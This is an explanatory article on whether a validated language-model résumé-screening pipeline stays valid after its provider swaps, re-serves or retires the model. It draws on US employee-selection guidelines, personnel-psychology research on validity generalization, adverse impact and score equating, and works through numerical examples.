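# Whether a validated AI decision pipeline stays valid after its model is swapped or updated

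## What it means to validate a pipeline, and how its model can change

An AI decision pipeline is the whole procedure that turns a case into a decision. For a job application, it includes the résumé, the prompt (the written instructions to the model), the language model, the rule that turns the model's answer into a score, the cutoff, and whatever a human then does with the result. Organizations often test such a pipeline before they rely on it for hiring or other high-stakes decisions. Many of them are deployers, who rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and providers replace, reconfigure and retire their models several times a year. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study hiring tests and performance at work, faced a related problem long before language models existed. They had to work out how long an employer may keep relying on a study of a test,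 and how far from the study's original setting. They developed their answers for tests that stay the same until somebody rewrites them.

### A résumé screener

A hypothetical employer gets 1,000 applicants a year for one kind of job. A language model scores each résumé from 0 to 100 against a rubric, and the employer interviews the 300 highest-scoring applicants. In a validation study, the scores correlated 0.30 with supervisors' ratings of job performance a year after hiring.

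A correlation of 0.30 between scores and performance is more useful than it sounds, even though scores account for only 9% of the variance in performance. If scores and performance both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relation, the top 30% of applicants by score average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on the score, and so 0.30 × 1.16, or about 0.35, standard deviations above the mean on performance. If the employer hired them all, about 64 in 100 would outperform the median applicant, compared with 50 in 100 hired at random.

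The *Standards*, which three American associations for education research, psychology and measurement publish jointly, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By that definition, the employer cannot simply say it has "a valid model". Some theorists object that the definition confuses what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. Shepard (2016) defends it, arguing that interpretation and use form one idea and that validation research has to ask whether a test is adequate for a specific purpose. The dispute matters less for the screener than it might, because a new model puts the meaning of the score in doubt even when the use stays the same. Under either view, the employer's evidence supports reading this score as a sign of future performance when choosing whom to interview for this job, but not using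 it to set salaries.

The evidence must also cover the pipeline as a whole. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, argue that evaluation must cover more of the workflow as more of it is automated. Good results on matching single candidates to single jobs are weak evidence that the full workflow finds the right people, and a gain on a company's private logs does not prove better hiring or better work. A provider's benchmark scores are even further removed from the employer's use.

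### What counts as evidence

Four federal agencies jointly adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, which are part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The guidelines contain the classic list of acceptable evidence for American employers, which consists of three kinds of study.

A criterion-related study consists of data showing that a procedure predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of job performance. The screener's 0.30 is this kind of evidence, which is the slowest to collect because the employer can observe performance only for people it hired, after they have worked for a while.

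Content evidence shows that the procedure covers important aspects of the job. For the screener, an analyst would list the job's main tasks and check that the rubric covers them. Much of this evidence concerns the rubric, which stays the same when the model changes. But it supports the scores only if the model applies the rubric as written. If the model gives higher scores for polished prose when the rubric doesn't call for it, evidence that the rubric is sound no longer supports the scores.

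Construct evidence concerns a characteristic that underlies job performance. If the employer describes the score as a measure of "experience in leading people", the employer needs data showing that the score tracks this experience and that the experience matters in the job.

Reliability, which is separate from validity, is how consistent the scores are when the pipeline scores the same case again under the same conditions. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same résumé may get 71 today and 66 tomorrow. This random error weakens the score's correlation with everything else. In classical test theory, the observed correlation is proportional to the square root of the reliability. If the screener's reliability was 0.80 when the employer validated it and a change lowers it to 0.50, the 0.30 correlation becomes 0.30 × √(0.50/0.80), or about 0.24, even though the model's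 judgment is on average as good as before. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, since a model that scored résumés by counting their words would be perfectly consistent but probably useless.

Whether a pipeline is valid depends on exactly how its output is used. The Code of Federal Regulations guidelines warn that evidence sufficient for a pass/fail screen may be insufficient for ranking applicants with the same procedure. If an employer validated the screener for choosing 300 interviewees and later makes offers in order of score, it has changed the use without changing the model.

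### Same selection rate, different result

Suppose the 1,000 applicants fall into two demographic groups of 500 each. With the old model, the employer interviews 160 people from group A and 140 from group B, which gives selection rates of 32% and 28%. After the provider replaces the model, the employer still interviews 300 people, but 170 come from group A and 130 from group B, so the selection rates become 34% and 26%.

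Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, federal agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group rate as evidence of adverse impact.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 160 of 500 (32%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 30% | 0.875 |
| New model | 170 of 500 (34%) | 130 of 500 (26%) | 30% | 0.76 |

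Ten interviews have moved from one group to the other. Seven would have been enough to fall below the four-fifths threshold, since 133 against 167 gives a ratio just under 0.80. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Here the four-fifths rule and the test of statistical significance agree. The old gap is about 1.4 standard errors wide, which chance could easily produce, and the new one is about 2.8, which chance would seldom produce.

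The guidelines do not require a validity study of a procedure without adverse impact. Once a procedure has adverse impact, they treat it as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets certain alternative conditions. A model swap that introduces adverse impact therefore creates a need for validity evidence, but the evidence on file describes the old model.

An employer that watched only its overall selection rate could not have noticed anything wrong, because it always interviews the top 30%, whatever the scores are. Even a model that scored at random would produce 300 interviews. If the employer had used a fixed cutoff of 70 points, a harsher model would have passed fewer people, and somebody might have asked why.

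Learning that the new model's scores also correlate 0.30 with performance would not settle the question either. Two scores that each correlate 0.30 with the same outcome can correlate with each other anywhere from −0.82 to 1 (0.09 ± 0.91). Two models reading the same résumés will presumably agree far better than the bottom of that range, but equally valid models can still produce quite different lists of 300 names.

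### How the model can change

A deployer requests a model by its identifier, but the provider can change what that identifier returns. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of provider change. In version drift, the identifier still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it delivers that model, for instance through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or removes the model. Deployers also make their own changes, which gives five cases in total.

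| Change | Kind | Who decides | Who may not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alias points to a new model | Product drift | Provider | A deployer that does not follow the changelog |
| A dated snapshot runs on altered infrastructure | Version drift | Provider | Almost everyone outside the provider |
| A model reaches forced retirement | Product drift | Provider | Hard to miss if requests fail; easy if the provider redirects them |
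| The deployer upgrades | Chosen replacement | Deployer | Auditors, applicants, and the employer if a vendor runs the screener |
| Someone edits the prompt or settings | Same model, new pipeline | Deployer | Whoever keeps the validation file |

Some model identifiers are aliases, which the provider can point to a new model. Google says it "hot-swaps" its "latest" aliases with every new release, and it promises two weeks' notice by email only before breaking changes, which in programmers' usage are changes that stop existing code from working. A new model can change which applicants get high scores without breaking any code. In 2026 the alias for Google's fast Flash models moved to a new model on 21 January and again on 19 May, according to Google's release notes. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots behind the alias `chat-latest` on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August, each with a recommendation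 to use another model for production work.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it can change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is a pinned snapshot. Google advises most production applications to use a specific stable model, and says stable models "usually don't change". It released one such model, `gemini-3.7-flash`, on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later, from 8 October, routed requests for it to `gemini-3.8-flash`. An employer that had validated its screener on the older model in September would then have received scores from the newer model under the old name.

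**Pinned snapshots can be served differently.** Pinning a model removes most of this risk, but not all of it. Anthropic promises that a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) stay fixed for the life of its identifier, but says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. OpenAI tells developers that it may update the numerical configuration of its serving infrastructure a few times a year. Some changes are publicly dated. On 3 February 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster with unchanged weights, and on 13 March it corrected the image encoder of GPT-5.4 and told customers that no action was required. The encoder correction is close to the border between the two kinds of drift, and it would matter to an employer that submits résumés as scanned images. More often, as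 Facchini found in provider documents, providers give dates only for product drift, not for version drift.

**Forced retirement** is the easiest model change to notice, provided that the old name stops working. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice of six months for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews, with faster timelines where safety or compliance requires them. The company also emails customers who are actively using the model. On 11 June 2026 it gave notice that the first GPT-5 snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, would shut down on 11 December. Six months is ample time to rewrite software, but in that time the invented employer would receive about 500 applicants and no ratings of their performance a year after hiring. The recommended replacement may also differ substantially from the old model. OpenAI names GPT-5.6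 Sol as the replacement for that GPT-5 snapshot, for the reasoning model o3 and for a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so employers with three different validation studies are all directed to the same new model.

**Upgrades and edits.** When the deployer chooses a new model, its engineers know the date and the reason, but auditors and applicants may know neither. If the employer buys the screener from a software vendor, the vendor chooses the model, and the employer may know as little about the change as if the model's provider had made it. Prompt edits are even easier to miss. An engineer adds a sentence to fix the formatting of the output, and nobody thinks of it as altering a selection test. Settings also tend to change along with the model. OpenAI set the default reasoning effort of GPT-5.5, which governs how much the model works through before it answers, to "medium", so a pipeline that never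 specified the setting takes whatever default the new model has. In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the model's choice of words, along with two related settings, so a deployer that held temperature constant for reliability cannot count on being able to continue.

A deployer can avoid the changes a provider makes by running a model with published weights on its own machines. It then needs to track only its own upgrades and edits.

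### When the applicants or the job change instead

If next year's correlation is 0.20 instead of 0.30, the model is an obvious possible cause, but sampling error and changes outside the pipeline could also account for some of the drop. The score is *s* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the application and *f* is everything the pipeline does to it, and *y* is later performance. The correlation between *s* and *y* depends on *f*, on the mix of applications, and on how *y* depends on *x*. A new model changes *f*. If applicants start using chatbots to write their résumés, the mix of *x* changes, and scores may bunch together because everyone's prose is now good. If the employer changes the job from telephone sales to looking after existing accounts, *y* will depend on different parts of *x*, and the same model will predict less well even if it reads the same kind of résumé.

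Personnel psychologists have long dealt with changes in applicants and jobs. The guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations state that there are "no absolutes" in deciding when a validity study is out of date, and that employers should consider all the circumstances, including changes in the labor market and the job. That passage does not mention changes to the test itself, presumably because a printed test stays the same from one sitting to the next.

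An employer that kept last year's résumés and scores can isolate the model's effect on scores by scoring the same résumés again. Because the applications haven't changed, any difference beyond the normal variation between repeated scorings comes from the pipeline. Facchini built repeated audits on this principle. The prompt files from September 2025 and September 2026 match byte for byte, so the prompts can't explain why a model with the same name answered differently a year later.

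The employer's validation file contains a correlation between scores and job performance, an expert judgment of how well the rubric covers the job, a reliability estimate, and the ratio of two groups' selection rates. A new model might leave the rubric's coverage of the job unchanged and still push the ratio below four-fifths. A change in the randomness of the model's output could lower reliability without favoring either group. Psychologists have rules for applying a validity study to a new employer or a new job, but a new model changes the test itself. Which parts of the old evidence still hold after each kind of change?

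## How personnel psychology reuses validity evidence in a new setting

A criterion-related study requires time and a lot of employees, and many employers who want to use a test are short of both. Psychologists therefore developed rules for relying on someone else's study. The 1978 federal guidelines contain a short set of these rules, which works as a technical standard regardless of its legal force in 2026.

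### Borrowing a study under the federal guidelines

Suppose a bank wants to use a customer-service test to hire call-center agents. An insurer has already studied the test with 200 of its agents and found a correlation of 0.28 between scores and performance ratings. Under section 7B of the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, the bank may rely on the insurer's study if the study clearly shows that the test is valid, the two groups of agents perform "substantially the same major work behaviors", and the study includes evidence on fairness.

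The insurer's study has to meet the guidelines' technical standards. The correlation should generally be significant at the 0.05 level, which is easy with 200 agents because any correlation above about 0.14 would pass. Other requirements are harder to meet. The performance ratings must reflect important duties, and the insurer must have kept test scores from influencing them. If supervisors knew the scores, they may have rated high scorers more generously, and the correlation would partly reflect their trust in the test. The guidelines also warn against picking one good result out of many, since an insurer that tried 20 useless tests could expect one to reach significance by chance. Safeguards include a large sample and cross-validation, which means checking the result on people whose data played no part in choosing the test. The guidelines set no minimum correlation, but a low correlation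 from a large sample is subject to close review if the test has a large adverse impact.

To show that the jobs are similar, the bank needs a job analysis for its own agents as well as the insurer's, because jobs with the same title can involve different work. Agents at both companies might answer questions and log complaints, but the bank's agents might also spend a third of their time selling loans. Selling would then be a major work behavior that the insurer's ratings did not cover, so the bank could not rely on the insurer's study for the whole job.

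The guidelines define fairness more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A test may be unfair to a group if the group's lower scores do not correspond to lower performance. With a validity of 0.28, a group that scores half a standard deviation below another should perform about 0.14 standard deviations lower on average. If the group performs just as well, the test underrates its members. A test can have adverse impact without being unfair in this sense. The insurer's study should cover every race, sex and ethnic group that is a significant factor in the bank's labor market. If the study doesn't, and the bank has too few employees to investigate fairness itself, the bank may use the study until other research shows unfairness or its own investigation becomes feasible.

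Even when all three conditions are met, Section 7D bars the bank from relying on the study if other variables are likely to affect validity significantly. The bank would then have to run its own study or follow the rules for unvalidated procedures, for instance by changing the test to remove its adverse impact. The guidelines do not list the variables that count. Supervision could well be one, if the insurer's agents took the test in a supervised room and the bank's applicants take it at home, where they can look up the answers. The same restriction applies to a study that covers several units of one organization and to studies that employers run together. How often employers can reuse validity evidence therefore depends heavily on how common such variables are, which psychologists have debated for half a century.

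Section 9A does not accept a test's general reputation as evidence of validity. It also excludes the test's name or descriptive label, promotional literature, figures on how often employers use it, and the testimonials or credentials of sellers and consultants. Under Section 7A, the employer is responsible for compliance even if it bought the test from a vendor. Before signing a contract, the bank should therefore find out whether the vendor has the necessary validity evidence and will hand it over.

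Under section 5K, an employer that has shown validity needs no new studies until the existing one is due for review. At that point, the employer should consider the validation strategy the study used and any changes in the labor market and the job. Even if nothing is wrong with the existing study, the employer should also investigate if someone presents another procedure that has less adverse impact and is well supported for the same job in comparable conditions.

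The guidelines also let an employer continue to use a procedure with incomplete evidence of validity if the existing evidence is substantial and a study to supply the rest is already under way, provided such a study is feasible. If the study fails to demonstrate validity, the employer cannot rely on interim use as a defense.

### Transportability, synthetic validity and validity generalization

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the field's American professional body, gives a fuller account of how to generalize validity evidence in its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (fifth edition, 2018). The American Psychological Association approved this edition as an authoritative guideline. The *Principles* describe three routes: transportability, synthetic validity and validity generalization.

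The bank attempted transportability, which justifies using a study from one workplace at another by showing that the two are alike in the ways that matter, above all in the content of the job. This assumes that the relation between scores and performance will carry over if the workplaces match in these ways. The evidence often comes from a single study, so an employer that relies on it also takes on that study's sampling error. With 200 agents, a correlation of 0.28 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.40, so even if the two jobs were identical, the bank would know the test's validity only roughly.

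Synthetic validity, also called job-component validity, could help the bank with its loan sellers. An analyst breaks the job into components and looks for evidence, from any job that includes a given component, that particular tests predict performance on it. Suppose the customer-service test correlates 0.30 with performance at handling complaints, a sales test correlates 0.25 with performance at selling, and each test correlates 0.10 with the other component. Suppose also that the correlation is 0.30 both between the two tests and between the two components. If the bank adds the two test scores and weights the components equally, the total score should correlate (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10)/2.6, or about 0.29, with overall performance. This estimate doesn't require an earlier study of a job that combines these duties. The method assumes that a test predicts a component equally well in every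 job that includes it, and that the analyst has identified the components that matter.

The case for synthetic validity is strongest if validity depends mainly on the match between what a test measures and what the employer wants to predict. Hough and Oswald argue in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that this match explains much of the variation in validity between studies. For example, a test of judgment in interpersonal situations predicted performance in medical schools oriented toward patient care but not in those oriented toward basic science. However, they also report a meta-analysis by Nye and colleagues in which matching narrow mental abilities to job tasks had no substantial effect on validity. Nye and colleagues suggested that the performance measures may have been too broad to show an effect, but an employer relying on synthetic validity would usually have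 to work with similarly broad ratings.

Validity generalization draws on many studies of the same kind of test instead of one. A meta-analyst combines them to estimate the test's average validity and how much that validity really varies between settings. If it varies little, an employer can infer, without a local study, that the test will be valid in its own setting. This assumes that the tests are similar enough for an average to be meaningful, and that the new setting resembles those already studied. For example, a firm with six bookkeepers is too small to run a meaningful study of its own, but it might rely on dozens of studies of arithmetic tests for clerical work.

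### How much of the variation is chance

Correlations from small studies vary a lot even if the test works equally well everywhere. Suppose the collection consists of studies with 68 employees each, and the average correlation is 0.25. The variance that sampling error alone should produce is approximately

(1 − 0.25²)² / (68 − 1) = 0.879 / 67 = 0.0131.

If the correlations in the collection have a variance of 0.0196, sampling error accounts for about two-thirds of it (0.0131/0.0196). The remaining variance of 0.0065 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.08.

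The remainder is an estimate of how much the studies' correlations would still differ if every study had an enormous sample. If those underlying correlations follow a bell curve, 80% lie between about 0.15 and 0.35. The reported correlations would be much more scattered, with 80% between 0.07 and 0.43. So in this example the test is useful in almost every setting, but clearly more useful in some than in others.

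An employer that read the studies one at a time could easily conclude that the test works at some companies and not at others. With a sample of 68, a correlation must be about 0.24 or higher to reach significance at the 0.05 level. If the true correlation were 0.25 at every company, nearly half the studies would still fail to reach significance.

Some of the remaining third may also come from the way researchers ran the studies. For example, supervisors' ratings are more reliable in some jobs than in others. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites average reliabilities of 0.46 for ratings of managers and 0.61 for ratings of other employees. A test that correlates 0.35 with true performance in both groups would correlate about 0.24 with the managers' ratings and 0.27 with the others'. Psychologists call influences like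 this statistical artifacts. After they subtract the effects of the artifacts they can measure, the remaining variation comes from real differences between settings and any artifacts they could not measure.

An employer can use the same arithmetic to decide how much weight to give a small study of its own. Suppose a company tests 68 employees and finds a correlation of only 0.10. A Bayesian estimate, a method Sackett and colleagues refer readers to, combines this result with the collection's average and gives more weight to the more precise figure. The local result gets a weight of 0.0065/0.0196, or one-third, and the average gets two-thirds, so the combined estimate is 0.20. The local study would deserve more weight if validity varied more between settings. If validity didn't vary at all, the company could almost ignore its own result.

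### The dispute over situational specificity

Until the mid-1970s, most personnel psychologists believed that a test's validity was specific to the situation. Ghiselli wrote in 1966 that a test for a given job was very likely to be more valid in one organization than in another, as DeSimone and Fezzey recount in *Is it also time to revisit situational specificity?* He knew about sampling error, but he attributed much of the variation to differences between jobs that were the same only in name. If he was right, an employer would need a local study nearly every time it adopted a test.

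In 1976, Frank Schmidt, Jack Hunter and a colleague argued that excessive faith in small-sample studies might account for much, if not all, of the apparent variation in a test's validity between settings. A year later, Schmidt and Hunter argued more strongly that if statistical artifacts explain the variance in validity for a given combination of job and test, the doctrine of situational specificity is false and validities generalize across settings. Their meta-analytic method became standard. In one review that DeSimone and Fezzey cite, 83.5% of published meta-analytic estimates in organizational research relied on it.

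James and colleagues objected in 1986 that this inference affirms the consequent. If validity generalizes, artifacts will explain the variation between studies, but the fact that artifacts can explain it does not prove that validity generalizes, because something else may have produced the same pattern. Similarly, a fair coin often gives five heads in ten tosses, but so does a slightly weighted one, so that result does not prove a coin is fair.

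The objection is logically correct, but the finding that artifacts explain nearly all the variance still supports Schmidt and Hunter to some extent, because that finding is more likely if validity is constant than if it varies widely. How much it supports them depends on the number of studies. In the worked example, a third of the variance remained after accounting for sampling error. With ten studies, chance alone would produce that much variation about one time in seven, and an analyst could easily dismiss a real difference between workplaces as chance. With fifty studies, chance would do so about one time in seventy.

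In 1992 James and colleagues added the more damaging criticism that artifacts can be correlated with real features of the setting. For example, supervisors who oversee their employees closely might know them well and rate them reliably, but those employees would also have less freedom in how they work, so differences in ability may matter less. True validity would then be lower where ratings were more reliable. An analyst who assumed that reliability and true validity were independent would misjudge how much true validity varied.

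Later reviews mostly found evidence against the strong version of validity generalization. According to figures DeSimone and Fezzey assembled, Cortina found in 2003 that artifacts typically explained only 21.7% of the variance, far less than the two-thirds in the worked example. Carlson and Ji found that the standard deviation of true effects exceeded 0.05 in 73% of cases. Tett and colleagues estimated that accounting for moderators (features of the studies that change the size of the effect) reduces the remaining variation by 73.1%.

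The result from Tett and colleagues is partly good news for anyone who wants to reuse evidence. If recorded features of the studies explain most of the variation in their results, an employer can look for studies that match its own setting on those features and expect them to be a better guide than the overall average. Reuse would be much harder if workplaces differed in ways no outsider could see, as Ghiselli described.

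DeSimone and Fezzey conclude that the strongest form of validity generalization is indefensible, but that validity generalization and situational specificity are not mutually exclusive. A test can be valid in nearly all settings while its degree of validity varies considerably. An employer can therefore have good reason to expect some validity without knowing whether the correlation will be 0.15 or 0.35. That may be enough for a cheap test with no adverse impact, but it is less satisfactory if the employer has to justify a large adverse impact or choose between two tests with similar average validity.

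### The 2022 corrections

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that average validities were "considerably lower than previously thought", although selection procedures remained useful. They compared their estimates with Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, which had been cited more than 6,500 times.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Standard deviation across settings | 10th percentile |
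|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire with empirical scoring | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

Much of the change concerns range restriction. If a company hires only high scorers, its employees have similar test scores, and the correlation between those scores and job performance is lower than it would be among all applicants. A formula corrects for this, but it requires an estimate of how much narrower the spread of scores is among employees than among applicants. Researchers can measure this in a predictive study, where they test applicants and wait for performance data, but not in a concurrent study, where they test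 only current employees.

Earlier meta-analysts had generally applied the average range restriction from predictive studies to all studies, about 80% of which were concurrent. Sackett and colleagues argued that range restriction is usually slight in concurrent studies, because the company hired those employees by some other method. Under the standard formula for direct selection on the test, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.35 if the spread of scores among employees is 70% of the spread among applicants, but only 0.28 if it is 90%. Where Sackett and colleagues had no sound basis for estimating the restriction, they did not correct for it.

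Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disputed this in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, identifying conditions in which range restriction has a meaningful effect in concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues agreed that such conditions exist, but replied that the original hiring method would have to correlate above 0.70 with the test under study and the company would have to have hired at most one applicant in ten. They considered this implausible as an average for the studies in question. Critics also pointed to older meta-analyses in which predictive and concurrent studies produced roughly equal raw correlations, which would be surprising if only the predictive studies had heavy range restriction.

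Both sides accept the correction formula but disagree about how much the range of scores has narrowed, which concurrent studies cannot show. Leaving out the correction assumes that the narrowing is negligible, which understates it for some tests, while using an average from a different kind of study overstates it for others. Whoever is right about the old data, newer data on mental ability tests give some support to lower estimates. In 113 studies from this century, Griebe and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.23 after them. They suggested that jobs had changed, with less manufacturing and more teamwork, so ability now accounts for less of what employers mean by good performance. If so, an employer that relied on the old average would have been using evidence about a different mix of jobs.

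The spread of validities matters as much as the average for an employer that wants to borrow evidence. Structured interviews have the highest average in the table, but 80% of their validities range from 0.18 to 0.66. Biographical questionnaires with empirical scoring, which give weight to answers that have predicted performance, have a slightly lower average but a higher 10th percentile. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer them for that reason.

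They also give several reasons why validity varies so much under a single label. "Interview" may cover quite different methods, some organizations design their procedures more carefully than others, and researchers measure performance in different ways. They advise employers to look for results from similar jobs and situations instead of relying on the overall average, and say that a local study can still be worthwhile when a meta-analysis exists. DeSimone and Fezzey warn employers about corrected figures. A company has to work with the unreliable ratings and the range of scores it has, so its own study will probably find a correlation closer to the uncorrected one.

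### AI-based assessments and the current editions

SIOP (2024) states that the *Principles* apply to all selection procedures, including those that use AI and machine learning. In January 2023, SIOP released more specific recommendations on validating and using AI-based assessments in hiring. Section 1.3 of the recommendations covers generalizing validity evidence, section 2 covers the consistency of scores, and section 4.4.2 covers updating a validation.

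An AI-based assessment can in principle use any of the three ways of generalizing evidence, but some are more practical than others. Validity generalization needs a large collection of studies, and in 2023 Sackett and colleagues were still anticipating one for newer methods such as the automated scoring of essays and video interviews. Synthetic validity requires knowing what the score measures. Hough and Oswald warn that AI tools risk "black-box empiricism", in which the data or the algorithm is too opaque to tell which characteristics of a candidate the score reflects. Transportability needs only one sound study and a careful comparison of the jobs, so an employer with a new kind of assessment will probably try it first.

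Consistency is harder to establish for a language model than for a multiple-choice test, which any two clerks with the same answer key should score identically. The federal guidelines call for standardized administration and scoring, and an employer can check the scoring by submitting the same résumé to the model repeatedly. But a candidate who applied again a month later would probably word the résumé somewhat differently, and the new wording could change the score even if the model always gave identical text the same score. An employer that measured only repeated scoring would therefore overestimate how consistently it scores people.

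The 2018 SIOP *Principles* are still current, but they follow the 2014 edition of the joint *Standards*, which is under revision. In *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and its partners named the committee that would write the new edition. AERA and the National Council on Measurement in Education invited comments on the committee's work at sessions in 2026. The committee has proposed major changes to the chapters on applications, which include workplace testing, and to those on test development, scoring and documentation. Until it finishes, employers have to apply the 2014 edition to assessments that use language models.

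## Whether rules made for a new job can cover a new model

The bank borrowed the insurer's study to cover a different job, but it used the same test. When an employer's provider swaps the model, the test changes even though the job doesn't. The employer still receives the same kinds of résumés, uses the same rubric and has supervisors rate the same work, but a different procedure now turns each résumé into a number. Every rule for borrowing a study is written for cases where that procedure stays the same.

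Nobody appears to have published an application of the borrowing rules to a change of model. Tippins and colleagues (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns*, made a much broader request, calling on psychologists to extend the standards for employment tests to tests based on AI and machine learning. The nearest parallel in method comes from economics, where a standard framework is used to judge surveys about what people would pay for a good. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) examines which parts of that framework apply to language models. Theoretical validity, such as whether demand falls as the price rises, transfers unchanged. Reliability gains a new dimension, stability across model versions. Criterion validity has no direct analogue, because a model never pays. It is easier to check in hiring, because employers can observe how well the people they hire perform. Still,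 extending the hiring rules from jobs to models is reasoning by analogy, and an employer could not cite the federal guidelines to support the result.

### Section 7B after a swap

Section 7B of the guidelines requires similar jobs, evidence of validity and evidence of fairness. A model swap always meets the first requirement because the job hasn't changed. The major work behaviors are the same, and one job analysis covers the job before and after the swap. Meeting this requirement therefore doesn't show that the pipeline is still valid. The requirement is a real test when an employer borrows a validity study for a different job, and the bank's loan sellers failed it.

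The validity requirement becomes ambiguous when the model is swapped. It calls for studies that clearly demonstrate that "the selection procedure" is valid, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether two procedures are the same. The drafters had no need to explain this, because two employers that buy the same printed test obviously use the same procedure. After a swap, the old study still meets the requirement if the procedure is "our rubric, applied by a language model", but if it is "our rubric, as this particular model applies it", no study of the current procedure exists. An unchanged model identifier isn't enough to show that the old study still applies, because section 9A rules out inferring validity from a name.

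The fairness requirement carries over, but the old finding may not. The labor market is the same, so the fairness study has to cover the same groups as before. The earlier study found that gaps in scores matched gaps in performance, but a new model can widen the gap in scores without changing anybody's performance. In the invented screener, selection rates of 32% and 28% correspond to a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations between the groups' average scores, and rates of 34% and 26% to about 0.23. If the smaller gap fairly reflected later performance, the larger one underrates group B, unless validity has also fallen by half.

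Section 7D bars borrowing when other variables are likely to affect validity significantly. In ordinary borrowing this is a proviso, but after a swap it is the only part of section 7 that still separates good cases from bad ones, because a new model is such a variable if it evaluates résumés differently. An employer with no evidence either way would be rash to assume that it doesn't.

Even if both models are valid, a swap can break the Code of Federal Regulations' requirement that scoring be standardized. If a model alias is switched to a new model halfway through a hiring round, two applicants for the same vacancy get scores from different procedures.

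The analogy lacks a counterpart to job analysis. An analyst can watch call-center agents at two companies, list what they do and compare the lists. Nobody can yet make comparable lists of what two language models base their résumé scores on. The rubric describes only what they should base them on. So the models have to be compared by their scores, and testing specialists have long experience of comparing scores when part of a test has changed.

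### Alternate forms and score equating

Testing companies write several forms of the same exam, partly to prevent cheating, and one form always turns out a little harder than another. Equating converts scores so that people can use them interchangeably. The simplest version matches averages and spreads. If *x* is a score on the new form, its equivalent on the old one is

old average + (old SD / new SD) × (*x* − new average).

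Suppose the old model's scores averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 12, and the new model's average 52 with a standard deviation of 10. A new score of 62 is 10 points above the new average, so on the old scale it becomes 60 + (12/10) × 10, or 72.

This conversion doesn't help the employer that interviews the 300 highest scorers. The converted score rises steadily with the original score, so the applicants stay in the same order and the same 300 get interviews. The conversion would help an employer that uses a fixed cutoff.

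In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how much such corrections help, using twelve models that scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If a school had switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' average would have appeared to drop by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. Anchoring each version to 100 human-scored essays removed nearly all of that drop. Individual scores improved much less. Averaged over the models, the typical error against the human scores fell from 191 points to 160 with a simple offset and to 154 with linear equating. For the harshest of the cheap models, with a pass mark of 600, the offset cut wrongful fails from 56% of all essays to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%.

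This limit can be explained by treating a score as a weighted sum of judgments on several criteria, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) does for models that review research proposals. A change in the overall offset shifts every proposal's score by the same amount, so a conversion can undo it. But if the weights change, two proposals with the same old score can get different new scores, and no function of the old score can reproduce both. The paper's mathematical model also allows for a new version that gives nearly every proposal the same score, in which case the scores differ too little for a conversion to be useful.

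*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists strict requirements for professional equating of two test forms. The forms must measure the same construct under the same conditions, with reliabilities that are equal and high. The conversion between them must be symmetric, so that converting a score to the other form's scale and back returns the original, and it must be the same whichever group of people supplies the data for estimating it. Test takers at every level of ability should have no reason to prefer one form over the other. Moses describes these requirements as aspirations that real tests seldom meet perfectly, but little in the process of swapping a model even aims at them. A testing company builds both forms from one specification, whereas a provider builds its next model to be better at many things, without using the employer's rubric as the specification for any of them.

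When two models differ in reliability, equating can make their scores look alike overall and still be unfair to individuals. Suppose the screener with a fixed cutoff of 70 gets a new model that judges the same quality, but with a reliability of 0.50 instead of 0.80. Equating restores the new model's 1,000 scores to the old average of 60 and standard deviation of 12. But an applicant whose scores from the old model would average 64 now passes about 21% of the time instead of 13%, and one whose scores would average 76 passes about 62% of the time instead of 87%. The weaker applicant should prefer the new model and the stronger one the old, so the swap fails the indifference requirement.

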